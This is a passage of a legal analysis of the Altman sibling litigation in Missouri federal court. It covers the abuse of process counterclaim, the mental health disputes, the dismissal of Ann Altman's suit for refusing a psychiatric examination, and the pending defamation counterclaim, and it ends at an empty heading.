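The abuse of process claim was a closer question, because Missouri courts do not usually hold people liable just for filing a lawsuit. Judge Bluestone quoted earlier decisions under which a person who pursues a case to its normal conclusion has not abused the process, "regardless of evil motive", and he treated the exceptions as "rare".

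Ann Altman argued that her brother had to identify something abusive that she did after she sued. The judge disagreed, relying on a case that Ann Altman had cited herself, *Wells v. Orthwein* (1984). In *Wells*, the Missouri Court of Appeals recognised that suing for a "collateral purpose", an aim outside what the lawsuit could properly achieve, can be an abuse of process.

Judge Bluestone held that Sam Altman had alleged such an aim by saying that his sister sued to "escalate the pressure" for financial autonomy. The judge added that even if that were not enough, her alleged wish to embarrass him and retaliate was another such aim. The judge also noted that she might eventually prove otherwise.

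### A similar counterclaim that failed

Less than six years earlier, another judge of the same court, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, had dismissed an abuse of process counterclaim in *Anderson v. Hansen* (2020). Katherine Anderson alleged that Jeffrey Hansen, who also worked for the insurer Aflac, had drugged and raped her during a work event in St. Louis in 2018. Hansen said that the sex was consensual and that she had made a false police report. He counterclaimed for defamation, abuse of process and other wrongs. The motion before Judge John Ross concerned only the abuse of process claim.

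Hansen said that Anderson's side had sued to extract money from him with false accusations. Almost a year before the suit, their lawyer had written inviting him to negotiate. His lawyer refused and accused them of extorting a settlement from Aflac, and they never replied. Hansen argued that their silence showed an improper purpose. Judge Ross assumed that it did but still dismissed the claim. He held that under Missouri law, knowingly bringing an unfounded suit to make someone pay is not by itself an abuse of process.

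Judge Ross contrasted this with *Lambert v. Warner* (2012), in which a Missouri court found an abuse. Someone had repeatedly filed and dropped cases to run up the other side's costs, with no intention of getting a decision. Hansen had also relied on *Lambert*, but the judge found that the words in Hansen's quotation that most helped his argument, about extracting money from another person, did not appear in the opinion.

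The two counterclaims differ mainly in what each man says his accuser wanted. Hansen said that Anderson's side wanted him to pay them, which is the normal result of winning a suit for damages. Sam Altman says that his sister wanted the family to change how it supported her, which a court could not have ordered in a suit over alleged abuse. Ann Altman also agreed that suing for a result the law did not intend would be enough, so the judge only had to decide whether her brother had alleged that she sought such a result.

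This distinction is thin. In *Robinett v. Tarr*, which Judge Ross drew on, the defendant alleged that the plaintiff had sued him over a false accusation to "intimidate and coerce him to pay her money", and the judge dismissed his claim. Sam Altman's allegation of financial pressure sounds much the same. His other allegation, about embarrassment and retaliation, resembles the bad motives that Missouri courts usually disregard. Judge Ross even quoted *Wells*, the case Judge Bluestone used against Ann Altman, for the rule that an ulterior motive alone does not make a lawsuit abusive.

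Judge Bluestone did not have to follow *Anderson*, because one federal district judge's decision does not bind another, even in the same court. But the case suggests that a different judge might have dismissed Sam Altman's abuse of process claim. It does not help his sister on defamation, because Anderson's side had not asked Judge Ross to dismiss that part of Hansen's counterclaim.

### The amended complaint and the fight over punitive damages

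Ryan Mahoney, one of Ann Altman's lawyers, said after the ruling that her side would "continue with discovery as scheduled", according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Sister's Abuse Claims Against Him Dismissed for Now*. Discovery is the pretrial stage in which each side obtains evidence from the other.

Sam Altman responded to the amended complaint on the night of April 15. He again asked the judge to dismiss the whole suit and made two arguments specifically against punitive damages, according to Stempel's *OpenAI CEO Altman seeks dismissal of sister's punitive damages claims* and the fuller version on Ynetnews.

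Sam Altman argued that the statute does not authorise punitive damages, because it mentions only damages for "injury or illness". Missouri allows punitive damages for deliberate wrongs such as battery, but Ann Altman had lost her tort counts, so she now had to show that the statute allowed them too. Damages for an injury normally means compensation, which supports his reading. But those words come from the sentence that sets the deadline for suing, and the legislature may not have been thinking about punitive damages when it wrote them. She could also have pointed out that the next section of Missouri law, on child sexual abuse material, limits plaintiffs to "actual damages" plus costs and fees, while the statute she was using does not include the word "actual".

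His other argument was that a court cannot award punitive damages for things he allegedly did as a child. She alleges that the abuse continued after he became an adult, so even if the judge had agreed with him, she could still have sought punitive damages for the later years, as well as compensation for the whole period.

It is unclear whether Judge Bluestone ruled on either argument before October 2026. That month, he dismissed her suit because of the refused medical examination, which left her with no claim on which a jury could award punitive damages.

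## How did Ann Altman answer in August 2026, and what did she say about her mental health?

In a court filing, Ann Altman denied defaming her brother Sam, maintained that he had abused her, and asked the judge to throw out his claims against her. She also denied being mentally ill, but said she had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and that the abuse caused it. TMZ's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s Sister Fires Back at His Claim* (2026) described the filing on August 11.

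A second report, *New filings allege Sam Altman of abusing his sister, causing her PTSD* (Sunil, 2026), supports part of TMZ's account. It quotes pages of the filing that the podcaster Katie Miller posted on X to argue that people should not trust Sam Altman with superintelligence. The quotations match what TMZ reported about the PTSD diagnosis, the denial of mental illness and the money Ann Altman received in the past. Only TMZ reported what she said about a house her brother offered her, his current payments and not naming him online, so those points are less certain.

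Ann Altman had already listed PTSD in her January 2025 complaint, though Sunil's headline makes it sound like a new allegation. Her August 2026 answer mainly responded to her brother's allegations about her.

### What kind of document was it?

The filing looks like an answer to the counterclaim. TMZ reported that Ann Altman admitted some of her brother's allegations and denied others, which is what a party does in an answer. Under the federal rules, a court generally treats any allegation she does not deny as admitted.

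Ann Altman's PTSD was part of her own case against her brother. Miller's post said she "admits she suffers from PTSD", which makes it sound like a concession.

TMZ wrote that she was asking the judge to "toss the lawsuit". Lawyers routinely end an answer with a request like that, and the judge does not have to rule on it. To get a ruling before trial, she would normally have to file a motion. Her motion to dismiss had failed in March, when the judge had to assume her brother's allegations were true. Denying those allegations in an answer would not change that ruling. She could have moved for summary judgment instead, in which a judge decides whether, on the evidence, a reasonable jury could find for the other side.

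An answer narrows what the other side has to prove. Ann Altman admitted that she had posted about the alleged abuse, so her brother would not need to prove that. Her denials do not count as evidence in the same way, so to persuade a jury that she told the truth, she would have to testify or bring other evidence.

She would also normally argue in her answer that some of his claims came too late, but neither TMZ nor Sunil says she did.

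It is unclear why she answered in August. A party who loses a motion to dismiss normally has 14 days to answer, which would have given her until April 3. She may have had more time, or her brother may have refiled his counterclaim when he answered her amended complaint. Osborne-Crowley (2026), in *Altman v Altman*, reports that a judge let her own case go ahead in August, and a defendant usually has to answer after such a ruling. But TMZ had her filing by August 11, so the ruling, his answer and hers would have had to follow one another very quickly.

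Ann Altman was representing herself by then, according to Sunil. Both of her law firms had asked to withdraw, citing a "general breakdown in the attorney-client relationship" (quoted in Giacomazzo, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s Sister Pushes Back on ‘Unrestricted’ Mental Exam*). That may explain why her answer included remarks a lawyer would probably have left out, such as that her brother likely thought her "less intelligent". Federal judges generously interpret filings by people without lawyers, so Judge Bluestone could have treated her request as a motion if she had argued it like one.

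### The money and the house

Ann Altman admits that her brother paid "for bills and other expenses" years ago, but denies that he supports her every month now. The family wrote in January 2025 that she "receives monthly financial support" and that they expected this to last for the rest of her life, as Hetzner reported.

Both statements could be true. The family wrote theirs nineteen months before TMZ described her filing, and the payments might have changed in that time. In his counterclaim, Sam Altman also describes support that he and the family gave through their late father's estate. If the estate makes the monthly payments, his sister could truthfully deny that he does. Bank records should show who paid what, so jurors would not have to rely on either sibling's word.

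She also told the court that he had offered to buy her a home and that she had declined because of the terms, according to TMZ, which did not report the terms. The family had mentioned such an offer in January 2025, writing that they would buy her a house "through a trust" (quoted in glamnews' *OpenAI Boss Sam Altman Denies Sister Ann Altman's Allegations*). Ann Altman could have lived in the house, but a trustee would have legally owned it for her benefit and might have been able to stop her from selling it or borrowing against it.

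She objected to the family's help in general because she saw it as controlling. In the passages Sunil quotes, she said that her brother and their mother, Connie Gibstine, had tried to "micro-manage her career choices" while supporting her, and she called this "a clear pattern of control". Sam Altman also describes help that came with conditions, but he attributes them to her mental health and behaviour.

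The offer of a house could help either side at trial. Ann Altman's lawyers could ask why someone who made up accusations to get money would turn down a free house. But her brother says she wanted money without conditions, and someone who wanted that might well refuse a house held in trust.

Her complaint about control also helps both of them. It supports his claim that she resented the family's conditions on the money, which is the motive he alleges. But her account ties those conditions to the alleged abuse, which she described as part of a "campaign" to "control and dominate" a younger sibling. A jury that believed her might therefore see the conditions as more of the same behaviour.

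### Did she name him in her posts?

According to TMZ, Ann Altman said she never named Sam in her posts and had referred only to "older siblings". That is hard to reconcile with her 2021 Twitter post, in which she accused "mostly Sam Altman". Judge Bluestone quoted the post in his March ruling, and Osborne-Crowley quotes and links to it.

TMZ may have made Ann Altman's denial sound broader than it was. Her brother quoted the phrase "older siblings" from her TikTok videos, so if she was responding to a paragraph about those videos, she may have meant only that she did not name him in them. If she meant all her posts, his lawyers could show jurors the 2021 post and ask why they should believe her about anything else.

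The question matters because the 2021 post is probably too old for Sam Altman to sue over, and it is the only one of the judge's examples in which Ann Altman names him. The judge did not list every post, so Ann may have named him in later ones. If she did not, the defamation claim would depend entirely on posts that don't name him.

The law does not require her to have named him. As Judge Bluestone noted in the passages published by The Volokh Conspiracy, a statement can refer to someone "by reasonable implication" if at least one other person understood it that way.

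A court considers what the audience already knew when deciding what the words could mean. Suppose a woman with one brother writes that "my brother stole from our mother". A stranger wouldn't know who he is, but the family's friends would, so he could sue. People who follow someone online may also remember her earlier posts, so Sam Altman could use the 2021 post to show whom his sister meant later.

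"Older siblings" is harder to tie to Sam Altman, because Ann Altman has three older brothers. California courts sometimes let a member of a small group sue over an accusation against the group, but generally not if the group has more than 25 members. Three brothers is a small enough group, but she didn't write that all of them had abused her. Someone who saw only that video might suspect each brother without being sure about any of them. A viewer who remembered the 2021 post would probably think of Sam and Jack, whom she had accused in it.

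Sam Altman also needs a witness who recognised him in the March 2023 post, preferably someone who read it and did so in 2023. Hetzner, who described the post as addressed to him, would be a weaker witness because Hetzner was writing two days after Ann Altman had named her brother in a lawsuit, when it was easy to work out whom she meant.

In March the judge concluded that her statements "either explicitly or implicitly refer to" Sam Altman, but the judge was drawing every inference in Altman's favour, which a jury would not have to do.

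Ann Altman doesn't seem to deny that she meant her brother, since she maintained in the same filing that he abused her. But whether the posts were legally about him also depends on how her audience understood them.

### The dispute over mental illness

Ann Altman's family raised her mental health in a joint statement on January 7, 2025, the day after she sued. They wrote that "caring for a family member who faces mental health challenges is incredibly difficult", according to glamnews, and that she "refuses conventional treatment", according to Hetzner. They did not name a diagnosis. Hetzner understood them to be blaming her accusations on illness. That is a natural reading, although they did not say so explicitly in the sentences quoted.

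Two months later, in his counterclaim, Sam Altman used the point differently, to explain why the family had limited her money.

He raised it again in August 2026, while the two sides argued over the medical examination. He said his sister had put her mental health at issue by seeking damages for psychological injuries, according to TMZ's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's Sister Fighting 'Unrestricted' Medical Exam Over Alleged Abuse* (2026). She replied that only her PTSD was relevant.

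In her answer, Ann Altman said that her brother had "slanderously characterized her" as mentally ill, both in the counterclaim and on social media, to "silence her". Although slander legally means spoken defamation, not written, she was accusing him of much the same wrong that he accuses her of.

There is no report that Ann Altman has brought her own defamation claim over the statements about her mental health. She could not easily sue over what Sam Altman wrote in the counterclaim, because the privilege that protects her complaint also protects his court papers. The family's public statement is different, because a California appeals court held in *Rothman v. Jackson* (1996) that this privilege did not cover statements to the press. In that case, a lawyer sued Michael Jackson and his representatives for telling the press that he had helped make up abuse accusations to extort money. But if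 Ann Altman sued over the family's statement, she would probably have to prove that what they wrote about her mental health was false, and her medical history would become central to the case.

Ann Altman's accusation that her brother wants to silence her does not rebut his defamation claim either. A plaintiff can sue partly to silence someone and still be right that the person's statements were false.

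### Can she deny being mentally ill and still claim PTSD?

Ann Altman seems to be rejecting the idea that mental illness explains her accusations, while saying that the abuse she alleges injured her. Her two statements may look inconsistent because psychiatrists classify PTSD as a mental disorder.

Ann Altman had described her difficulties publicly long before this filing. Hetzner wrote in January 2025 that she had been "very open" about mental, physical and financial problems, and inferred that she did not dispute the family's account. But she attributed those problems largely to the alleged abuse, which the family denied.

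No court has made a finding about her mental health. In March, Judge Bluestone repeated the words "serious mental health issues" only when describing Sam Altman's allegations. In October, he dismissed her suit without a report from the court-ordered examination, because she had not attended it. He has not found that she has PTSD, or that anything her brother did caused it.

### What could a diagnosis prove?

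A diagnosis of PTSD would not prove that the abuse happened. The standard psychiatric criteria require the patient to have gone through a traumatic event, but a clinician usually learns about the event from the patient. The clinician can ask about nightmares or whether the patient avoids reminders of the event, but cannot check who did what in a family home in 1997. Even good evidence that someone had suffered a trauma would not show who was responsible.

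Ann Altman said her PTSD was a "direct and proximate result" of abuse by her brother, a standard legal phrase for causation that she had also used in her complaint. At a trial on her own claims, the jury would have had to decide whether what she said was true.

A diagnosis of another illness would not disprove the abuse allegations. People with mental illnesses can be victims of crimes and describe them accurately. A lawyer who wanted to use a witness's illness to cast doubt on her account would need evidence that it affected her memory or perception of the events.

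An expert also cannot tell jurors whom to believe. In *United States v. Azure* (1986), the federal appeals court that covers Missouri overturned a criminal conviction because a paediatrician had testified that a child's account of abuse was believable. The judges thought the jury should have decided that. So even if Ann Altman had attended the examination, the examiner probably could not have testified about whether she was telling the truth.

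Her medical records might be more useful for their dates. Neither TMZ nor Sunil reports when she received the diagnosis. If she told a clinician about the alleged abuse before her family refused her money, that would be strong evidence against her brother's claim that she made it up because they refused. Federal rules let a jury hear a witness's earlier statements for this purpose if she made them before the supposed motive to lie arose. The records would help her much less if she first told a clinician after the argument about money.

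### Can he argue both that she is ill and that she lied?

Sam Altman can argue both, but one argument may weaken the other. He has to prove actual malice, so he would lose on defamation if jurors decided that illness had led her to sincerely believe in abuse that never happened. This is true whether or not she is ill.

He does not appear to have responded to this point directly. But in the counterclaim he largely avoids the problem by using her mental health to explain why the family was cautious about money, and the money to explain her accusations. His lawyers have consistently described her as acting deliberately. According to Sunil, he called her lawsuit an attempt at extortion. TMZ reported that in October 2026, when he accused her of seeking followers, he said there were serious reasons to believe she had not sued "to litigate her claims in good faith".

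Those are mostly claims about why she sued, and a person can sue for a bad reason while believing everything in her complaint. She had also been accusing him publicly for more than three years before she filed. To prove actual malice, he needs evidence of what she believed when she wrote each post.

Sam Altman may not have to show that his sister invented everything. The US Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that a speaker is reckless if she had serious doubts about whether her statement was true. If Ann Altman had told a friend that she wasn't sure her memories were real, for example, and then posted the accusation as fact, a jury might find her reckless. There is no public evidence that she ever said anything like that.

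A judge would probably not make Sam Altman choose between describing his sister as ill and describing her as calculating, because federal rules let a party make inconsistent arguments. Jurors might be less forgiving if his lawyers described her both ways on the same day.

Ann Altman has a similar problem. Her best defence is that the accusations are true, and her lawyers could add that she sincerely believed them even if they were false. That argument could defeat the defamation claim, but it would invite the jury to consider that she might be wrong. Her lawyers might therefore prefer to leave the point to the judge's instructions on actual malice.

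## Why was her own lawsuit dismissed in October 2026?

Judge Bluestone dismissed Ann Altman's suit because she would not attend a psychiatric examination, after he had warned her that refusing would end the case. 凤凰网 reported that he also wrote that she had missed other deadlines over the past year. The judge could grant Sam Altman's request to dismiss the suit without considering whether the alleged abuse took place.

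Sam Altman wanted the examination because his sister was claiming damages for psychological harm, including PTSD. Lawyers call this an independent medical examination, although the side that asks for it usually chooses and pays the clinician.

### How the dispute developed

According to TMZ's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Claims Sister Alleging Abuse Dragging Feet* (2026), Sam Altman asked the judge in July 2026 to order his sister to meet the deadlines in the case and to warn her that she could lose it if she didn't. He said she had not handed over documents he had requested, and had not agreed on a date for the examination or for her deposition, in which his lawyers would question her under oath before trial. He argued that without the documents he could not defend himself or pursue his counterclaim.

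The warning was worth asking for, because an appeals court is more likely to uphold a dismissal if the plaintiff knew it was coming.

By August, the examination was set for August 26. Giacomazzo reported that the court held an informal discovery conference on August 21. Judges use these meetings to try to settle disputes over evidence without full written arguments.

Ann Altman still objected, saying she had learned the conditions and scope of the examination less than a week beforehand and had never agreed to discuss anything except her PTSD claims. She called the doctor's plan to assess "any mental disorder" an attempt to "profile the entirety" of her mental health. Her brother replied that her allegations justified an "unrestricted" psychiatric interview and that the doctor could ask her about the alleged abuse, TMZ reported.

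The press has reported no other reasons for her resistance. It also has not reported when the judge gave his warnings, or whether she missed the August 26 appointment, a later one or both.

Her brother's complaints in July had included the lack of a deposition from her. She eventually gave one, then posted parts of the recording on X, TikTok and other platforms, which led to another dispute. He asked the judge to make her confirm within three days that she had destroyed all confidential videos and transcripts of the deposition. He said she and her lawyers had insisted that she could publish the whole video. TMZ reported his request on October 19, and the judge dismissed her suit the next day, but the coverage doesn't link the dismissal to the request.

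### Her changing lawyers

Ann Altman had no lawyer when she argued about the examination in August. Bloomberg Law reported that Ryan Mahoney spoke for her after the March ruling, but by mid-July neither of her law firms still represented her. By October she had lawyers again, including Laura Politi and Santos Perez. 凤凰网 wrote that Perez had represented her all along, which conflicts with the months she spent without a lawyer.

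Perez withdrew in October and said in a statement, "I continue to believe in Annie", Reuters reported. Lawyers leave cases for reasons such as unpaid fees or disagreements about strategy, and their duty of confidentiality usually stops them from explaining why. The statement suggests that Perez did not leave because of doubts about Annie Altman's account, though a former lawyer would be unlikely to express such doubts in public.

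It is hard to know how much the gap in representation hurt her. In July, a lawyer could have proposed written limits on the examination, before the two sides were arguing over an appointment a few days away. A lawyer would also have told her that a judge can end a case over a refusal. But she had lawyers again before the dismissal, and the judge had warned her himself.

### When can a court order an examination?

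American federal courts once had no power to order a plaintiff to have a medical examination. In *Union Pacific Railway v. Botsford* (1891), Clara Botsford sued a railway after an upper berth in a sleeping car fell on her head. The railway wanted a surgeon to examine her, but the Supreme Court refused to order it because it thought a person's control over her own body mattered more.

Since 1938, Rule 35 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has allowed a court to order a physical or mental examination if a party's condition is "in controversy" and the other side shows good cause. The order must name the examiner and set the time, place, manner, conditions and scope.

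The leading case on those two tests is *Schlagenhauf v. Holder* (1964). Robert Schlagenhauf was driving a Greyhound bus when it hit the back of a truck. Passengers sued several people and companies, including him, and the truck's owner claimed he had been unfit to drive. Judge Holder, the trial judge, ordered him to undergo nine examinations by specialists, including psychiatrists. Schlagenhauf took the unusual step of asking a higher court to block the order.

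The Supreme Court set the order aside. It held that someone who wants an examination has to give real grounds for it, and that merely accusing the other driver of being unfit isn't enough. Some evidence of a problem with Schlagenhauf's eyesight might have justified an eye examination, but nothing supported the broader physical and mental examinations.

The Court treated plaintiffs who claim an injury differently. Schlagenhauf had not claimed to be injured, and his opponents raised the subject of his health. A plaintiff who seeks damages for a mental or physical injury raises the subject herself, and the Court said that her claim usually puts the injury in controversy and gives the defendant good cause to have it examined, without further evidence.

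That rule easily covers Ann Altman's case. She alleged that her brother's abuse had caused her psychological injury, including PTSD. In *Turner v. Imperial Stores* (1995), a federal court in California listed a claim of a specific psychiatric disorder, such as PTSD, among the things that can justify a psychiatric examination. The court refused to order one in that case because the plaintiff had claimed only the ordinary distress that anyone might feel after being wronged, and some other federal judges refuse on the same ground.

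### Could she have avoided it by dropping the PTSD claim?

A plaintiff can often avoid a psychiatric examination by giving up damages for psychological harm. In an ordinary battery case, she may then recover less money, but her case can continue because battery does not require lasting injury. A jury can find that the defendant touched her unlawfully and award a token sum.

After the March ruling, Ann Altman no longer had a battery claim and was suing under the childhood sexual abuse statute. It allows damages only for an "injury or illness" that the abuse caused, though the injury can be purely psychological. She had also alleged physical injury, so dropping the psychological claim might not have ended her case. But she would then have had to prove physical harm from events that she says ended about twenty years ago.

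The March ruling therefore made her mental health more important to her case than it had been when she first sued.

### Was the examination too broad?

Ann Altman had a reasonable argument about the scope of the examination. *Schlagenhauf* gives a defendant good cause to examine the injury a plaintiff claims, but not everything about the plaintiff. If Ann was claiming PTSD, her brother had to explain why the doctor needed to look for other disorders.

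His answer, though, was that she claimed abuse had caused her symptoms, so he was entitled to look for other causes. Poor sleep and anxiety can come from PTSD, but they can also come from depression, another illness or a different traumatic event. A psychiatrist who asked only about PTSD could not properly rule those out. Her complaint also alleged psychological injury "including" PTSD, so PTSD was not the only psychological harm she claimed.

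The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar disagreement in *Vinson v. Superior Court* (1987). A job applicant alleged that her interviewer had sexually harassed her and that she still suffered emotionally. The court allowed a psychiatric examination because, by blaming the defendants for her distress, she had raised the question of whether something else had caused it. But it did not let the examiner ask about her sexual history, because the defendants had not shown a good enough reason. *Vinson* applied California's rules, so Judge Bluestone did not have to follow it, but it shows how a judge can allow a broad examination and still exclude some subjects.

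Her complaint about late notice is harder to assess. If the judge had already issued an order under Rule 35, it should have set out the conditions and scope, so she should have known them. But she spoke of what she had "agreed" to discuss, which suggests that the two sides had arranged the August examination between themselves, as the rules allow. In that case, a dispute over the terms would have been a good reason for the judge to set them, but not for her to keep refusing after he had told her to attend.

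### What can a judge do when a party refuses?

Rule 37 lets a judge penalize a party who disobeys an order about evidence. The judge can treat a disputed fact as proved, stop the party from presenting certain evidence, pause the case until the party obeys, or dismiss it. Rule 41(b) separately lets a judge dismiss a case if the plaintiff disobeys an order or the rules, or fails to move the case forward. The news reports do not say which rule Judge Bluestone used.

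The judge could not jail or fine Ann Altman for contempt if she stayed away from the examination, but she risked losing her case. Disobeying a court order is normally contempt, but Rule 37 makes an exception for orders to undergo a physical or mental examination. The Supreme Court applied that exception in *Sibbach v. Wilson* (1941), after a judge ordered Hertha Sibbach jailed until she agreed to a physical examination. The justices narrowly upheld the power to order examinations but held that the judge could not jail her for refusing.

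The US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, which covers Missouri, regards dismissal as an extreme penalty. In *Schoffstall v. Henderson* (2000), it said that a court can dismiss a case under Rule 37 only if a party was ordered to provide the evidence, the party wilfully violated that order, and the violation prejudiced the other side by damaging its ability to present its case.

The reports describe warnings but do not quote an order to attend the examination. A judge who warns a plaintiff that he will dismiss her case if she does not attend has almost certainly told her to attend, but the exact wording could matter, because it would help her if the order was unclear about what she had to do. Rule 41(b) is a little more flexible because it covers any court order and also a plaintiff's failure to follow the rules.

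**The violation had to be wilful.** According to Reuters, the judge wrote that Altman's sister had "refused to appear". If that is right, this requirement is probably the easiest to meet. In *Hunt v. City of Minneapolis* (2000), the Eighth Circuit explained that, for a dismissal under Rule 41(b), a violation is wilful if the plaintiff disobeyed on purpose, even if she did not act in bad faith. Altman's sister could therefore have violated the order wilfully even if she sincerely believed that the examination was unfair.

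Courts treat a party who cannot obey an order differently from one who refuses. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the Supreme Court held that a trial judge should not have dismissed a Swiss company's case for failing to produce bank records when Swiss law prevented it from doing so. Ann Altman might have been able to make a similar argument if she had given the judge evidence from her own clinician that the examination would seriously harm her, but there is no report that she did.

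Sam Altman's argument that he had been prejudiced was weaker than it had been in July, because his lawyers had since questioned his sister under oath. But a deposition is a poor substitute for a psychiatric examination, since a lawyer can ask about symptoms but cannot diagnose them. At trial she could have called her own clinician to testify that she had PTSD, and he would have had no expert who had met her. Courts generally treat that as a serious disadvantage.

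The Eighth Circuit said in *Chrysler Corp. v. Carey* (1999) that a judge should also consider whether a milder penalty would be enough, but does not have to choose the mildest. The obvious alternative here was to bar her from presenting evidence of psychological injury. That would have fit the refusal, since her brother would no longer have needed to test an injury that the jury would not hear about. But her claim required an injury, so excluding the evidence might have come close to dismissing the claim anyway.

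The other missed deadlines make the dismissal easier to defend, because a year of them looks more like an unwillingness to take part in the case than a disagreement about the terms of one appointment. The Eighth Circuit held in *Burgs v. Sissel* (1984) that people without lawyers must also obey court orders, so the months she spent representing herself would excuse little.

On the facts reported, the dismissal was harsh but probably within the judge's power. The best argument against it would be that he never properly decided how broad the examination should be before he punished her for refusing it. Whether that argument holds depends on what he said at or after the August conference, which the news coverage does not report.

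### Are these examinations fair to people who allege abuse?

A person who says she was sexually abused may find such an examination distressing even if the examiner is careful. She has to discuss the alleged abuse with a stranger hired by the accused person's lawyers. The examiner is not treating her and sends a report to the other side, so what she says is not confidential in the way it would be with her own therapist. If the questions cover her whole life, the defence may learn about old illnesses or relationships that have little to do with the case. Some people would rather not sue than go through this.

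That concern is especially understandable in Ann Altman's case, because her brother and the rest of the family had already publicly attributed her accusations to mental health problems. She had good reason to expect his lawyers to use an examination covering "any mental disorder" to support that claim.

Sam Altman denies abusing her, and she was asking a jury to make him pay for an illness she says he caused. If only her own clinicians could assess her, he would have to accept their diagnosis or dispute it without evidence. A second examiner might notice a problem the first missed, or might agree with the first, which would help her.

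Judges have many ways to make an examination less harmful:

- They can limit how long it lasts and require the examiner to list any psychological tests in advance.
- They can choose a different examiner, for instance one with experience of treating trauma.
- They can forbid questions about unrelated parts of the plaintiff's life, including her sexual history. Federal evidence rules already keep most of that history out of civil trials over sexual misconduct.
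- They can order both sides to keep the report confidential.
- Some allow an audio recording or an observer, although many federal judges refuse because it might affect the interview.

By October, Ann Altman had already answered questions under oath, so the examiner could have read the transcript and spent less time asking her about the alleged abuse. Psychiatrists often want to hear an account for themselves, but a judge could have limited how much she had to repeat.

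These protections help only someone who asks for them and then attends the examination. Ann Altman could also have attended under protest and later asked the judge to keep anything irrelevant from the jury. The examination would still have been intrusive, but she would have kept her case.

### What does "with prejudice" mean for her?

凤凰网 reported second-hand that the dismissal was with prejudice, which bars Ann Altman from bringing the same suit in that court again. This is very likely correct, because under Rule 41(b) a dismissal for disobedience counts as a decision "on the merits" unless the judge says otherwise in the order.

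In this rule, "on the merits" describes the effect of the dismissal, which is that she cannot bring the same claim again. It does not mean that the judge weighed the evidence and rejected her account. If a tenant sued her landlord for flooding her flat and then refused to let anyone inspect the damage, a judge might dismiss her case with prejudice. The tenant could not sue over the flood again, even though no court had decided whether it happened.

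The October dismissal ended Ann Altman's right to sue over the alleged abuse. This is claim preclusion, which stops someone from bringing the same claim twice and can apply even if the first case ended before trial. Issue preclusion stops someone from disputing a particular fact again, but only if a court decided that fact. It doesn't apply here because the court did not decide whether the abuse happened. Her brother therefore cannot use the dismissal as proof that it didn't, and she can still say that it did when she defends herself against his counterclaim.

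She could not easily get around the dismissal by suing somewhere else. In *Semtek v. Lockheed Martin* (2001), a federal court in California had dismissed Semtek's claims as too late, and the company sued again in Maryland, where the deadline was longer. The Supreme Court held that the effect of such a dismissal in other courts normally depends on the law of the state where the first federal court sits, which for Ann Altman is Missouri. Missouri does not let a plaintiff bring the same claim again after a dismissal with prejudice. The justices added that federal law might apply instead if a state let plaintiffs sue again after a federal court dismissed their case for wilfully disobeying orders about evidence, because federal courts need to be able to enforce their own orders.

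A new suit would also miss the statute's age limit because, unlike her amended complaint, it could not be treated as filed in January 2025. She would have to rely on the alternative deadline, which her public accusations since 2021 make difficult.

### Why did he not get his legal fees?

凤凰网 reported that Judge Bluestone refused to make Ann Altman pay her brother's legal fees and costs, but the report did not give his reasons. The refusal is a little surprising. Each side in an American case normally pays its own lawyers, but Rule 37 requires the judge to charge a disobedient party for the expenses she caused, unless her disobedience was substantially justified or making her pay would be unjust. The winner can also usually recover some smaller costs, such as the price of transcripts.

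The judge may have thought that losing the case was punishment enough, or that she could not afford to pay. It is less likely that he thought she was justified in refusing the examination, because he would then have had little reason to dismiss her suit over it.

Sam Altman's request for legal fees also fits awkwardly with his explanation that he sought only one dollar on the counterclaim because he did not want to hurt his sister financially. Even part of those fees could have cost her far more than a dollar. Lawyers often include such requests in motions like this as a matter of routine, so the request may be weak evidence of what he personally wanted.

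## What happens to his counterclaim now that her suit is dismissed?

Sam Altman's counterclaim still seems to be pending. On October 21, the day after Judge Bluestone dismissed his sister's suit because she refused the medical examination, 凤凰网 reported, citing the Guardian, that the defamation claim was still going ahead. It did not mention his abuse of process claim, which the judge had also let proceed in March. The Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post covered only her claims.

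As of early December 2026, there are no reports that the judge has since dismissed the counterclaim, that Sam Altman has withdrawn it, or that the court has set a trial date. The counterclaim is therefore probably still pending without a trial date, though a short court order could easily go unreported.

### Why the counterclaim can outlast her suit

Suppose a builder sues a homeowner over an unpaid bill, and the homeowner counterclaims because the roof leaks. If the judge dismisses the builder's claim because the builder ignored a court order, the homeowner can still ask for damages for the leaking roof.

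Under federal Rule 41, once a defendant has filed a counterclaim, a judge generally cannot let the plaintiff drop her suit over his objection unless the counterclaim can continue without it. Otherwise, a plaintiff whose case was going badly could end the counterclaim by dropping her suit. Ann Altman did not drop her suit, but the same reasoning applies. If the October dismissal had automatically ended the counterclaim, she would have escaped it by disobeying the judge.

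### Can he withdraw it?

Under Rule 41, Sam Altman could withdraw the counterclaim on his own only until his sister answered it, which she appears to have done in August 2026. He would now need her agreement or the judge's permission.

The Eighth Circuit said in *Hamm v. Rhone-Poulenc Rorer* (1999) that a judge deciding whether to let a party withdraw a claim should consider whether the party has a good explanation, whether the withdrawal would waste the court's work, and whether it would harm the other side. The judge can also attach conditions, such as requiring the party to pay some of the other side's expenses.

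A withdrawal is normally without prejudice, so he could in principle sue her again over the same posts. She would have good reason to insist that he withdraw with prejudice.

Altman has reasons to drop the counterclaim. His sister can no longer win damages from him over the alleged abuse, and at a trial he would have to answer questions about it in public. But he has said he wants a finding that her accusations are untrue, and the October dismissal did not include one.

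### Can a federal court keep a claim for one dollar?

Because Sam Altman asked for one dollar, his claims depended on his sister's to be in federal court. He could have brought them there independently if he had asked for more than $75,000.

A federal court can hear such linked claims under its supplemental jurisdiction (28 U.S.C. § 1367). The usual test is whether the claims share a common core of facts. His defamation claim easily meets it, because both siblings' claims depend on whether the alleged abuse happened. His abuse of process claim is mostly about why she sued, so its connection to the alleged abuse in the 1990s and 2000s is looser, but probably still close enough.

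The reason her claims ended also matters. If the judge had found that his court never had power to hear them, for instance because both siblings were citizens of California, he would have had to dismiss the one-dollar counterclaim too. A dismissal for disobedience leaves that power in place, and section 1367 then lets the judge keep or dismiss the linked claims.

The claim still matters legally even though the sum is tiny. *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021) involved a college that had stopped a student, Chike Uzuegbunam, from speaking about his religion on campus and then changed its rules. The Supreme Court held that his request for nominal damages was enough for his suit to continue.

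### Should the judge keep it?

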